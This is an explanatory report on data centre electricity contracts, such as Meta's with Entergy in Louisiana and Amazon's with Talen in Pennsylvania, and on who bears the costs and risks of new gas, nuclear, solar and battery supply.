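Many of the largest data centres buy electricity under a special contract negotiated individually with the utility, rather than under a published tariff. Others buy from a particular power plant or have one built on site. To compare these deals, it helps to ask who builds the supply, who pays if demand falls short, how long the contract lasts compared with the equipment, and what the public can see.

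| Deal | Who builds the supply | Who pays if demand falls short | Contract and equipment life | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Entergy, Louisiana: first three gas plants | Entergy | Meta during the contract, others afterwards | 15 years; plants last about 30 | Settlement terms, but not Meta's use or bills |
| Meta and Entergy: seven more plants (proposed) | Entergy | Mostly Meta during the contract, others afterwards | 20 years; Entergy would recover plant costs over 20 or 32 | Redacted filings |
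| Georgia Power's large customers | Mostly Georgia Power | Large customers up to their minimum bills, others beyond that | Varies; new gas plants last for decades | General rules, but few contract terms |
| Amazon and Talen, Pennsylvania | Nobody: the nuclear plant already exists | Amazon and Talen | To 2042; reactor licences expire in 2042 and 2044 | Size and length, but not the full terms |
| Meta and Williams, Ohio | Williams, a pipeline company | Meta and Williams | 10 years; gas plants last longer | Permits, but not the price |

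These cases can show which risks a contract covers and which it leaves with other customers, but they can't prove that data centres raise or lower rates in general. Nobody can observe what Louisiana's rates would have been without Meta, and most of the disputed savings and losses are forecasts for plants that have yet to open. Deals that attract this much attention are also unusually large.

### Meta and Entergy in Louisiana

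Entergy Louisiana is a vertically integrated utility, so its regulator decides which plants it may build and who pays for them. In August 2025 the Louisiana Public Service Commission approved three 754 MW gas plants to serve a data centre that Meta is building in Richland Parish. Environmental, consumer and industrial groups objected, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

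The main protections for other customers appear in Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), which the commission's staff, Walmart and the Sierra Club also signed. Meta owes a minimum monthly charge, which Entergy later adjusts to reflect actual costs, and a termination fee if it leaves early. A guarantee from the parent company and credit insurance back these payments. Entergy must also try to get the most value from any capacity that Meta leaves unused.

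The commission approved the plants without approving the contract. It also agreed to treat the plants as system resources, which means they serve all of Entergy's customers and their costs can be included in general rates. Entergy plans to set aside some of Meta's payments to offset those costs. If that money runs out, Entergy may ask the commission to let it recover the shortfall from customers.

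The two companies divided the grid costs. Meta pays for $1.2 billion of substations and lines, while ratepayers owe at least $470 million for a new 60-mile line, according to BIZ Magazine. As with other shared lines, the right split is debatable. Entergy argues that the new line will improve the flow of power across its system, but Earthjustice says in *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* that the line is solely for the data centre.

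The contract lasts 15 years, according to Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency that recruits businesses. If Entergy spreads the cost of a plant evenly over 30 years, half the cost will remain when the contract ends. Other customers could still get a good deal, because Entergy's long-term plan already included four new gas units between 2041 and 2044, and a half-paid-for plant could replace some of them. But if demand turns out lower than Entergy expects, customers will pay for plants they don't need.

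Opponents also worry about how Meta financed the site. In October 2025, Meta sold most of the project to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, and it leases the buildings back for an initial term of four years. Earthjustice argues that this makes it easier for Meta to leave before customers have paid off the plants. But the lease is separate from the electricity contract, and ending it would not cancel the termination fee or the parent guarantee. The commission declined to investigate.

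### The seven-plant expansion

In March 2026 Entergy applied to build seven more gas plants, with a total capacity of about 5,300 MW, for a second Meta data centre next to the first. The plants would cost $12.9 billion, and batteries and transmission lines would bring the total to nearly $16 billion.

Meta would sign a 20-year contract. Entergy expects the deal to save its other customers about $2 billion over that time, on top of $650 million from the first deal, and says it is structured so that Meta pays its full cost of service. A Meta vice president quoted by Fortune (2026) said the company had worked with Entergy "so that Entergy's other consumers aren't paying our costs".

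Burgess (2026) examined Entergy's calculations as an expert witness for two groups that oppose the plan, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Entergy compared its costs and revenues with and without the new data centre. It estimated that other customers would benefit by $1.97 billion in present value if Meta renews the contract after 20 years, and by $991 million if it doesn't.

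Suppose those customers use 60 TWh a year, roughly what Entergy Louisiana sells now. At a discount rate of 7.42% (the return in the earlier substation example), $1.97 billion is equivalent to about $190 million a year for 20 years, or 0.3 cents per kWh. A household using 10,000 kWh a year would save about $32 a year. If Meta didn't renew, the saving would be about $16.

These savings are small compared with the roughly $28.5 billion of costs in Entergy's model. A cost overrun of 3.5%, or a similar shortfall in revenue, could eliminate the benefit in the case without renewal. Entergy told the parties that it had not tested what would happen if Meta used less power than forecast. In June, Entergy corrected a spreadsheet error that, according to Burgess, had changed the estimated benefit by about 100%.

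Costs can easily change by more than 3.5%. By May 2026 the projected cost of the first three plants and their transmission had risen nearly 12%, from $3.96 billion to $4.42 billion. Hawkins (2026), in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*, reported in November that one of the plants was over its original budget. Five of the seven new plants have only preliminary cost estimates, and Entergy has allowed about 5% for unexpected expenses.

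But cost overruns are less dangerous to households than the thin margin suggests, as long as Meta stays. Entergy plans to use fixed-price construction contracts, and it would raise Meta's minimum charge to cover any extra costs that regulators consider prudent. Burgess acknowledges both protections. The main remaining risk is that Meta might leave before Entergy makes the final adjustment, in about 2035.

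### Fuel, early exit and the years after the contract

Fuel is a clearer gap in the deal, because the minimum charge doesn't cover it. Entergy would charge Meta the average fuel cost across all of Entergy's plants, including fixed fees for reserving space on gas pipelines. The last three plants, in Pointe Coupee Parish, will probably need a new pipeline, which is likely to cost more than the existing average.

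In an invented example, Entergy's existing pipeline fees are $100 million a year and the new plants add $200 million. If the new data centre uses a third of all the electricity, it pays $100 million of the $300 million total. Other customers pay the remaining $200 million, twice as much as before, even though the data centre caused the entire increase. If the data centre uses less electricity than expected, it pays less and they pay more. Entergy suggested that profits from selling power to other utilities might offset some of these costs.

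If Meta ended the contract early, Entergy could ask to keep the new plants and charge its remaining customers for them. Burgess recommends barring Entergy from charging those customers until the original 20 years are over and it has met other conditions set by the commission. He also wants security equal to at least half of the plants' unrecovered cost.

Even if Meta stays for the full term, some plant costs will remain when its contract ends, which is expected in 2048. Entergy wants to recover the cost of the first four plants over 20 years and of the three Pointe Coupee plants over 32. Those three would cost $5.8 billion and are due to open in late 2030 and 2031, so with even payments about $2.7 billion would be left in 2048. Other customers would get working power plants for that money, but they would also take on the risk of future carbon rules and weak demand.

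Households might not receive any benefit either. Entergy has not studied how the deal would affect each customer class. Burgess warns that the surplus could stay within the class for very large users, which includes Meta's first data centre.

He recommends approving two plants now and putting the rest out to competitive bidding. This would give regulators time to see whether the demand appears. Entergy replied that approval in stages would be inefficient and cause needless delay.

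### How much Louisiana regulators let the public see

Entergy did not invite competing offers for the seven plants. It asked the commission to waive the requirement to do so under the Lightning Initiative, a fast-track process adopted in December 2025 for large new customers. To qualify, a contract must last at least 15 years, and its fixed revenue must cover at least half of the new capacity's fixed costs during that time. Meta's proposed minimum charge is supposed to cover all of those costs, but a future customer could qualify by covering only half.

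In April 2026 the commission voted 4–1 to fast-track the application, according to WBRZ's *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal for billions in energy investments* (2026). Commissioner Davante Lewis objected that the new process appeared only in a hearing transcript, not in the commission's published rules. He called eight months for seven power plants "a mismatch", WRKF (2026) reported.

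In August the commission voted 3–1 against issuing subpoenas, recommended by an independent judge, for information on the project's jobs and power demand (McEwen (2026), in *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). Opponents have since asked a court to stop the commission's vote on the plants, scheduled for December 16 (Hawkins (2026), in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

The missing demand figures matter because Entergy's forecast comes from Meta. Burgess could examine confidential parts of the financial model, but the public version of his testimony omits the data centre's maximum demand, its load factor and several of the break-even points. Under the earlier settlement, Entergy reports Meta's actual use and bills each year, but only the commission's staff may see them. If the first data centre used much less power than planned, households might not find out until their rates changed.

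### Georgia Power

Georgia Power is also vertically integrated, but its regulator combined special contracts with general rules. In January 2025 the Georgia Public Service Commission allowed the company to set special terms for new customers above 100 MW, such as longer contracts and minimum bills. Georgia Power must submit these contracts to the commission for review but can keep commercial details confidential.

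In July 2025 the commission froze Georgia Power's base rates until the end of 2028, except for storm costs. In December it approved roughly 10,000 MW of new supply, mainly for data centres. The freeze protects households for a few years, but it isn't evidence that data centres cost them nothing, because base rates exclude fuel and Georgia Power can ask to recover the cost of new plants in its next rate case.

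In the December agreement, Georgia Power committed to use revenue from large customers to put "downward pressure" of at least $8.50 a month on a typical household's bill from 2029 to 2031. The commission's staff estimated earlier in the case that the expansion could add $20 a month or more.

The $8.50 is a reduction from what the bill would otherwise be. If other costs rose by $15 a month, the household would pay $6.50 more and Georgia Power would still have kept its promise. The commitment also ends after 2031, while customers will pay for the plants for decades. Its value therefore depends on how many data centres open and how long they stay.

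### Amazon, Talen and the plant next door

In 2024 Amazon bought a data centre site beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania from Talen Energy, the plant's main owner. Talen planned to supply up to 960 MW directly, through a connection on the plant's side of the meter that measures its output to the grid, an arrangement called co-location. Because the power would not pass through the utility's lines, the companies expected to avoid most network charges.

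At the $100,000 per megawatt charged in the earlier invented region, a 480 MW data centre would avoid paying $48 million a year. Whether this counts as a cost shift depends on what it is compared with. If the data centre adds no network costs, other customers pay the same as before, but they lose the contribution it would have made to existing lines through an ordinary connection.

Utilities and plant owners have argued over this point. The utility Exelon estimated that one proposed co-location deal would shift $58 million to $140 million in costs to other customers, according to Harvard ELI. Constellation, which owns more US nuclear plants than any other company, and other generators called this a "phantom" cost, since most of it was payments that other customers had never received.

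They also disagreed about whether a co-located data centre uses the grid. Constellation described one that can't draw power from the grid as fully isolated from it. Exelon replied that the nuclear plant still has to run in step with the rest of the grid, so the data centre benefits from the grid even when it draws no power from it. Both sides had money at stake, because Constellation wanted to sell power to data centres and utilities earn profits by building lines to them.

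Co-location also affects market prices. If a data centre takes 480 MW from an existing plant, other buyers have 480 MW less, about the same as if the data centre had bought that power on the market. Either way, households can pay more unless someone adds supply. Nuclear plants provided 21% of the capacity that PJM bought in its last auction before March 2025. PJM's market monitor warned that prices would rise sharply if all of these plants supplied co-located customers.

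In November 2024, FERC rejected an attempt to raise the direct supply at Susquehanna from 300 MW to 480 MW because PJM had not justified the special terms. In June 2025, Amazon and Talen announced a larger deal, for up to 1,920 MW through 2042. Under this deal, Amazon's power passes through the grid and Amazon pays network charges. At the invented region's rate, those charges would total $192 million a year for the full 1,920 MW. They help pay for existing lines but don't replace the nuclear power that other buyers lose.

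In December 2025 FERC ruled that PJM's rules were unreasonable because they lacked clear terms for co-located customers. It ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service, including some that let a customer reserve less grid capacity than its total demand. In the invented region, a 1,000 MW data centre that reserved 200 MW would pay $20 million a year instead of $100 million.

That discount is fair to other customers only if the data centre can stay within 200 MW. When the plant next door shuts down for repairs, the data centre must cut its use or start its own generators. If it draws the full 1,000 MW from the grid instead, the utility needs enough equipment to supply all of it, but the data centre has paid for only one-fifth of that equipment.

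### On-site generation in Ohio and new rules in Ireland

Building a new plant on site avoids taking supply from the market. In New Albany, Ohio, where AEP Ohio had stopped accepting new data centres in 2023, Meta arranged for the pipeline company Williams to supply its campus directly under a ten-year contract. In 2025 Williams began work on two gas plants for the campus, with a total capacity of 400 MW.

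If the plants meet all the demand they were built for, AEP Ohio doesn't need to strengthen its grid and PJM doesn't need to buy capacity for those 400 MW. If Meta leaves after ten years, Williams has to find another buyer or absorb the loss. This protects local households better than most utility contracts do. However, the plants still compete with utilities for gas and turbines, and they can't help during a shortage if they supply only the data centre. The data centre also pays nothing towards the grid for the power it produces on site.

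Ireland has gone further by making new supply a general condition of connecting to the grid. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, and the grid operator had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. Under a policy the regulator adopted in December 2025, new data centres must provide enough generators or batteries, on site or nearby, to match the capacity they request, and this equipment must take part in the wholesale market.

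Because the equipment must take part in the electricity market, other customers can benefit from it when power is scarce, which isn't true of a plant that serves only its owner. After a transition period of up to six years, new data centres must also match at least 80% of their annual electricity use with additional renewable generation in Ireland.

Annual matching doesn't guarantee power on a windless evening, so the generators and batteries have to fill that gap. The policy addresses rising market prices more directly than a minimum bill does, but it is too new for its effect on Irish rates to be known. It may also be harder to copy in PJM, where one state can't control the demand that its neighbours add.

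### Do confidential contracts hide discounts?

Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe argue in a Harvard ELI paper that secret contracts let utilities subsidise data centres at other customers' expense. Utilities compete to attract data centre companies and earn a return on what they build for them. A utility may therefore offer a price below cost, then try to recover the difference from other customers in its next rate case.

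Regulators could miss this because a contract case and a rate case may define cost differently. In the earlier example, the data centre that was expensive to serve paid 8 cents per kWh, while its energy cost 3.5 cents and its share of new equipment another 8 cents. If the utility counted only energy in the contract case, the price would look profitable. The utility could then include the equipment's cost in general rates, and other customers would pay 1.2 cents more per kWh.

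Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on special contracts with data centres. They found that regulators often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. Few other parties took part, because joining a case is expensive and a contract's cost to any one customer is usually small. Confidentiality also made it harder to challenge the utility's figures. Some states also limit the review. Kansas allows its regulator to approve special rates for the sake of jobs and tax revenue, and Mississippi has removed its regulator's power to review contracts between utilities and data centres.

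Their most concrete evidence of a hidden discount involves Duke Energy, which gave one of its larger customers a discount worth $325 million when a competitor offered cheaper power. Internal documents, which became public only because the competitor sued, showed that Duke planned to "shift the cost of the discount" to others. The case shows that a utility had an incentive to shift costs and was willing to act on it, but the customer was a city utility rather than a data centre, so it doesn't show how common the practice is in data centre contracts.

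Utilities say confidentiality protects customers. Entergy Louisiana argued in its settlement filing that publishing sensitive market information would expose the company and its customers to a substantial risk of harm. That is reasonable for some details, since a supplier that knows a utility's plans can demand a higher price. It is a weaker reason to withhold how much power a data centre used last year.

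Data centre companies reply that they pay what they cost to serve, and sometimes more. The E3 study that Amazon commissioned found a surplus at the average site, though it covered only four utilities. Harvard ELI accepts that a utility could overcharge a wealthy technology company to reduce other customers' rates, but considers this unlikely to attract new data centres. Harvard ELI may underestimate how much companies would pay for a quick connection. Without the contract prices, neither side can show how often discounts or surpluses occur.

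Martin and Peskoe would prefer regulators to stop approving special contracts and put new data centres on public tariffs. If contracts continue, they point to Kentucky, whose regulator allows discounts only when a utility has spare generating capacity. A discount can last no more than five years or half the contract, whichever is shorter, and the price must exceed the marginal cost of serving the customer. Under these guidelines, the regulator rejected a contract with a cryptocurrency company because it didn't trust the utility's price forecasts. Several outside groups and the state's attorney general took part in that case, so the regulator had more than the utility's evidence to consider.

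### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. The presidential proclamation *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Federal Register, 2026) describes it as a guarantee that data centres' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs.

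The companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation they need and to pay for all the grid upgrades that serve them. They also promise to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for power and equipment whether or not they use them. If they did all of this on time, they would cover most of the risks in the deals above.

But the proclamation doesn't define an increase in household costs. One test would be to compare what a data centre pays with what it costs the utility to serve, which leaves out market prices. Another would be to recalculate market prices without the data centre, as PJM's monitor does. A third would be to check whether bills rose after the data centre opened, but this would include the effects of fuel costs, storms and everything else that changed. A company could pass the first test and fail the second, as the data centre in the theory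 section did when it covered all of its utility's costs and still left its neighbours worse off.

A company that orders a new power plant today may also need electricity for years before the plant opens. Until then, it has to buy from the existing supply, and in PJM its expected demand can raise capacity prices even before it starts using power. The pledge doesn't specify who should compensate households for those years.

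The proclamation sets no penalty and names nobody to check whether the companies keep their promises. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes the approach as industry self-commitment rather than a new legal mandate. Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* adds that utilities and regulators will have to turn the pledge into real protection. The White House expanded the pledge in July but kept it voluntary (Bordoloi, 2026, *White House Expands Ratepayer Protection Pledge for AI Infrastructure*).

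### What Microsoft and Anthropic promised

Microsoft had made its own promise in January 2026 to ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, including the grid equipment they need. The promise is fairly practical because regulators can act on it through ordinary rate cases. It addresses the costs that utilities can assign to Microsoft more directly than it addresses higher market prices.

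In February, Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres and to bring new generation online to match their electricity use. It said that until that generation is available, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises market prices, and would cover the increase.

This goes further than a promise to pay the cost of service and could be expensive. In the theory section's example, a 500 MW data centre raises the market price by $5 per MWh and costs its utility's other customers $50 million a year. To repay them, it would have to add 1.4 cents to the 8 cents it pays for each kWh.

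It is also hard to decide whom to repay. In PJM, higher prices reach customers of dozens of utilities in 13 states, and most of those utilities have no contract with the data centre. The amount a company owes also depends on how it is calculated. If several companies' data centres cause a shortage together, as with PJM's capacity prices, removing any one of them might eliminate much of the increase. Each company could be asked to repay most of the same money, or each could blame the others. Anthropic's announcement did not give a formula.

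Households can't normally enforce a company's public promise. A promise becomes much stronger when a state regulator writes it into a tariff or an approved contract, with a stated formula, financial security and the right to audit the figures. Meta signed the White House pledge three weeks before Entergy applied to build the seven new gas plants. Whether Entergy's other customers help pay for the new pipeline will depend on the terms that Louisiana's regulators approve.

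## Gas, wind, solar and batteries: the cost of supplying a load that never stops

Technology companies have promised to add new generation for their data centres, and the type they choose affects what other customers pay. Solar and wind farms produce cheap energy, but their output often doesn't match a load that runs day and night. Gas plants can run in almost any hour, but new ones have become expensive and slow to build, and their running costs follow the price of gas.

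### Why a cheap megawatt-hour is not a firm one

A 100 MW data centre running at full power all year uses 876,000 MWh. A 400 MW solar farm with a 25% capacity factor (average output divided by maximum output) produces the same amount, or 2,400 MWh on an average day. But if it produces all of that in ten hours of daylight, the data centre can use only 1,000 MWh directly. The farm has 1,400 MWh left over during the day, and the data centre needs that much from another source at night.

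A battery can store the surplus until then. If it loses 15% of the energy that passes through it, the solar farm has to grow to about 440 MW.

Then a cloudy week cuts solar output to 40% of normal. The data centre needs 16,800 MWh that week. The farm produces about 7,400 MWh and the battery starts with 1,400 MWh, which leaves a gap of 8,000 MWh. That is less than 1% of the data centre's yearly use, but it is expensive to fill. The table uses construction costs from S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026): $1,118 per kilowatt for solar, about $210 per kilowatt-hour for batteries and $2,293 per kilowatt for an efficient gas plant.

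| Supply | Share of yearly use covered | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|
| 400 MW of solar | 42% | $450m |
| 440 MW of solar and a 1,400 MWh battery | 99% | $790m |
| Same, plus 8,000 MWh of batteries | 100% | $2,470m |
| Same, plus 660 MW of solar instead | 100% | $1,530m |
| Same, plus a 100 MW gas plant instead | 100% | $1,020m, and fuel |

The last 1% costs so much because the extra equipment is little used in the other 51 weeks. The data centre could sell the output of the extra solar panels, but mostly in sunny hours when other solar farms are selling too. The gas plant is the cheapest backup here because it doesn't have to store a week's energy in advance.

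This example has only one bad week and no seasons. Winter days are shorter, so at most real sites the solar farm and battery would cover less than 99%. A grid has an advantage over a single site because it can combine solar with wind, which often blows at night, and import power from places with better weather. That reduces the need for backup but doesn't remove it, since calm, cloudy weather can cover a whole region.

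S&P Global did a similar calculation for a 627 MW data centre in West Texas that supplies its own power. To run on solar, it would need 2,705 MW of solar capacity and 903 MW of ten-hour batteries, and the power would cost $130 per MWh before tax credits. Power from an on-site gas plant would cost $61 per MWh. The comparison overstates the cost of solar a little, because it assumes that all the energy passes through the battery and incurs losses. But the solar system would still fall short during several cloudy days in a row. S&P Global also expects maintenance and breakdowns to stop the gas plant for about 9% of the year, or 788 hours, so the data centre would need backup in both cases.

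### Comparing the cost of different plants

Analysts usually compare power plants by levelised cost, which is the average price per MWh that a plant needs over its life to cover the cost of building and running it. These are the US figures without subsidies in Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an annual survey by a financial advisory firm:

| New plant | Levelised cost ($ per MWh) |
|---|---|
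| Onshore wind | 37–99 |
| Large-scale solar | 40–98 |
| Onshore wind with storage | 49–140 |
| Large-scale solar with storage | 61–156 |
| Combined-cycle gas (the efficient kind that runs for long periods) | 51–129 |
| Gas peaking plant (runs for a few hours at high demand) | 144–276 |

Solar and wind look cheapest on levelised cost, but that measure treats a MWh at noon as equal to one on a winter evening. EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) warns that comparing technologies directly in this way is misleading. The storage figures also need care because solar projects with storage commonly have batteries that last about four hours, which is enough for the evening peak but not for the 14 hours that the data centre in the example needs.

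Lazard also estimates the cost of covering the hours when solar and wind can't be relied on. It starts from the share of each project's capacity that the grid operator counts towards its reserve, and adds a charge for the rest. With that charge, solar and wind remain broadly competitive with combined-cycle gas. S&P Global's solar system costs more than twice as much as gas because it has to keep a data centre running by itself, whereas Lazard's solar farm is on a grid with many other plants and only has to contribute its share of the reserve. Lazard's estimate is more relevant to most customers' rates, since few data centres will leave the grid entirely.

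Batteries may be getting cheaper globally but not in the United States. According to Energy Central's *Battery Storage Costs Hit Record Lows*, BloombergNEF found that the global benchmark cost of a four-hour battery project fell 27% in 2025, to $78 per MWh. Lazard found in its 2026 survey that US storage costs rose, and blames tariffs on imported lithium-ion batteries. American customers may therefore be missing part of the saving.

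### Matching by the year and by the hour

A company that says it runs on renewable energy usually means yearly matching. Each year, it buys as many MWh of wind and solar power as its data centres use, no matter when the farms produce it. Hourly matching is stricter because the company has to match its use in each hour with clean power produced in that hour, normally on the same grid.

The 100 MW data centre meets the yearly standard with its 400 MW solar farm and no battery. If solar costs $60 per MWh, and the company sells its daytime surplus for $25 and buys power at night for $45, its energy costs about $72 per MWh. The data centre also needs 100 MW of capacity from the grid, which would add about $14 per MWh at PJM's latest auction price, bringing the total to roughly $85. With hourly matching from solar and batteries alone, the cost would be closer to S&P Global's $130, and the company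 would still have to cover cloudy weeks.

With yearly matching, the solar farm lowers market prices around noon, but the data centre still adds 100 MW of demand on a winter evening, when the grid may have little power to spare. Other customers could pay less by day and more at night, and the capacity price could rise almost as much as if the company had bought no solar power. Hourly matching with additional supply avoids most of these increases. A company could get much of the benefit for less money by matching 90% or 95% of its hours, since the last few per cent cost the most.

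Blanford and colleagues modelled how data centres' choice of power supply would change what developers build. If data centres buy the cheapest supply under current US policy, natural gas provides most of the new power. In the highest-demand scenario, developers would have to build gas plants at more than twice the recent average rate. If data centres instead match their electricity use in every hour with carbon-free power, developers build mostly renewables and batteries, along with new nuclear plants where feasible.

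Policy explains part of the preference for gas. In EPRI's 2024 analysis, wind and solar supplied more of the growth, but Congress has since cut back the tax credits that made them cheaper. A full investment credit lowers Lazard's best-case cost of solar from $40 to about $27 per MWh.

### What a new gas plant costs and how long it takes

Electricity from a new combined-cycle gas plant costs an average of $90 per MWh in Lazard's 2026 survey, up from $78 a year earlier (Gas Outlook, 2026). Plants that utilities are planning now may cost more. Developers with projects due after 2028 have received quotes of $2,400 to $2,600 per kilowatt, which Lazard estimates would raise the cost to about $107 per MWh. Lazard expects prices to rise further as those projects are built, then move back somewhat toward normal.

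Long waits for gas turbines are a large part of the problem. GE Vernova's backlog reached 116 GW in July 2026, and the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW and waiting times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Mitsubishi had a backlog of 35 GW of large turbines (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). These orders are worldwide and not only for data centres.

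A developer also has to build the plant once the turbine arrives. GridLab's *Gas Turbine Costs Report* (2025) found that new combined-cycle plants often couldn't start operating before 2030 or 2031. PJM is already short of capacity for the year that starts in June 2027, and a gas plant ordered today would come too late for several of PJM's capacity auctions.

Manufacturers are responding. Mitsubishi plans to double its output, and *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that the Italian company Ansaldo is coming back to compete with the three big suppliers. *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* (Industrial Info Resources) reports that the company's orders were still strong but slower in the latest quarter. Siemens Energy nevertheless thinks high demand could last until 2035, according to *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through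 2035* (Penrod, 2026). Turbine makers have an interest in predicting high demand, but they are also investing in factories that would lose value if they were wrong.

Most new US capacity is renewables and storage because developers can build them faster than gas plants, whether or not they are the cheapest long-run choice. According to an opinion article in Canary Media, they made up about 90% of additions in 2025 and are expected to make up 93% in 2026. These figures measure capacity, though, and a megawatt of solar produces much less energy over a year than a megawatt of gas that runs steadily.

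### Who bears the risk of higher gas prices

A solar farm's costs hardly change once it is built, but a gas plant needs fuel for decades, so its costs depend on the price of gas. Lazard assumes a gas price of $3.45 per million British thermal units and finds that a 25% change in that price moves the cost of combined-cycle power by about $7 per MWh, or 0.7 cents per kWh.

Other customers can become more exposed to gas prices even if the data centre pays for all its own fuel. Suppose a utility gets 4 of its 10 TWh from gas and builds gas plants to supply a data centre with another 3.5 TWh. Gas then provides 56% of its electricity instead of 40%. If the utility charges everyone the same average fuel cost, a 25% rise in gas prices adds 0.39 cents per kWh to every customer's rate, compared with 0.28 cents before the data centre came. If gas prices double, the gap grows to more than 0.4 cents.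 A minimum bill doesn't help, because it covers the cost of equipment, not fuel. The utility could avoid the problem by charging the data centre for the fuel burned in the plants built to supply it.

Energy Innovation's *Clean Energy Is The Cheapest Way To Meet Rising Demand* estimates that a repeat of the 2022 jump in coal and gas prices would add $40.5 billion to US electricity costs, or about 1 cent per kWh across all US electricity. Energy Innovation campaigns for clean energy, but the risk is real. The Strait of Hormuz crisis disrupted oil and gas shipments in 2026, although strong domestic gas production has partly protected American customers so far.

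### Do renewables lower prices or only make them steadier?

*The Energy Cost of AI and Data Centers* (Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang, 2026) concludes that building more renewables instead of gas has little effect on average electricity prices but reduces the damage from a rise in gas prices.

One study combined plans for 420 data centre projects, totalling about 113 GW by 2035, with regional supply curves built from individual power plants. If nobody adds generation, wholesale prices rise by 20% to 40% in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas. The national loss is small, about 0.07% of GDP in output from other industries, partly because electricity is only about 2% of production costs. New local supply brings that loss close to zero.

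The type of new supply matters little for the average price because an older fossil-fuel plant often still sets it. Suppose the last plant needed in an hour runs on gas and costs $40 per MWh. If developers add 1,000 MWh of cheaper supply, the plant that sets the price still costs $40, whether the new supply is solar at almost nothing or efficient gas at $25. The solar farm's owner keeps most of the $40, while the gas plant's owner spends much of it on fuel.

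If gas costs rise by 20%, output outside the data centre industry falls by roughly 0.15% of GDP, about twice the loss from data centres' demand at normal gas prices, according to *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026), HEC Paris' summary of the paper. New renewables reduce this loss, while new gas plants increase it. How much renewables protect households depends on the market. A vertically integrated utility with its own wind and solar farms passes their steady costs on to customers. In a restructured market, a gas plant may still set the price in many hours, so households benefit mainly if their supplier has bought renewable power at a fixed price.

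The model's biggest limitation is that it uses yearly totals and doesn't simulate individual hours or storage, so the solar farm in the 100 MW example would appear to match its data centre perfectly. Darmouni and colleagues therefore can't estimate the cost of keeping the power on during a cloudy week. They name reduced reliability and exposure to fuel prices as the two main risks of AI's demand.

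Darmouni and colleagues estimate that the new supply would also require an investment of $300 billion if it is all gas, or $800 billion if it is renewables with storage. That is about $2,700 or $7,100 per kilowatt of planned data centre capacity, close to what S&P Global's figures imply for the site in West Texas. At an annual charge of roughly 10% of the investment, the cost would be $30 billion to $80 billion a year. The model doesn't include how utilities would recover this cost, so a stable wholesale price in its results does not guarantee a stable retail rate.

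### The study that found increases of up to 57%

The most widely quoted forecast comes from a study in *Environmental Research Letters* by Jeremiah Johnson and colleagues. NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026) reports that by 2030 data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise electricity costs by 6% to 29% nationally and by as much as 57% in some regions, compared with a scenario in which neither grows.

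These increases are in wholesale prices, not in bills as the headline suggests. The study averages prices so that hours and places with more demand count for more. Fortune (2026) also describes the 57% as an increase in the cost of generation, and places it in Virginia. If the wholesale price there would otherwise have been $45 per MWh, a 57% rise would add about 2.6 cents per kWh for a household that bought all its power at market prices, or 14% of the average US rate. Virginia's utilities own many of their power plants, so most households there would see a smaller increase.

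Johnson and colleagues used a model that finds the cheapest way to build and run power plants in 26 regions. In the model, northern Virginia meets the new demand partly by running coal plants more, while Texas relies mainly on gas. The results depend heavily on the price of gas, with more of the new supply coming from renewables when gas is expensive. Bringing back federal incentives for renewables would reduce the cost increase. Spreading data centres more evenly across the country would lower the worst regional increases but hardly change the national average.

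*Data Center Growth Could Increase Electricity Bills 8% Nationally*, an earlier study by many of the same researchers (Blackhurst, Wade and colleagues), found an 8% rise in average generation costs and up to 25% in some markets. The earlier study gives a single national estimate and the new one gives a range of scenarios, so the higher figures in the new study don't necessarily mean the outlook has worsened that much. The latest Dallas Fed projection, a 12.3% increase in wholesale prices by 2028, falls within the new study's range.

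### Has fast building protected Texas?

In the Dallas Fed simulation, the effect on wholesale prices in Texas was less than $1 per MWh. Kay and colleagues think this is probably because developers there build quickly. Since 2020 they have built 28 GW of solar, 15 GW of wind and 15 GW of batteries, but only 4 GW of gas, according to Energy Innovation. Demand grew by 20% over five years.

The new capacity is large enough to make this explanation plausible. If the new solar farms run at 25% of capacity and the wind farms at 35%, they would produce about 12 GW on average. Texas data centres are on course to need 13.5 GW in 2026, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). Over a year, the new farms would produce nearly as much energy as all the state's data centres might use, and the batteries can carry some of the solar power into the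 evening.

But nobody has shown how much of the small effect is due to this. Kay and colleagues didn't test what would have happened in Texas without the new wind and solar farms. Texas also has cheap gas and many efficient gas plants, so the next plant in line may cost little more to run than the last. In the Dallas Fed's national projections, costs rise more when developers build fewer solar and wind farms, which supports the general idea.

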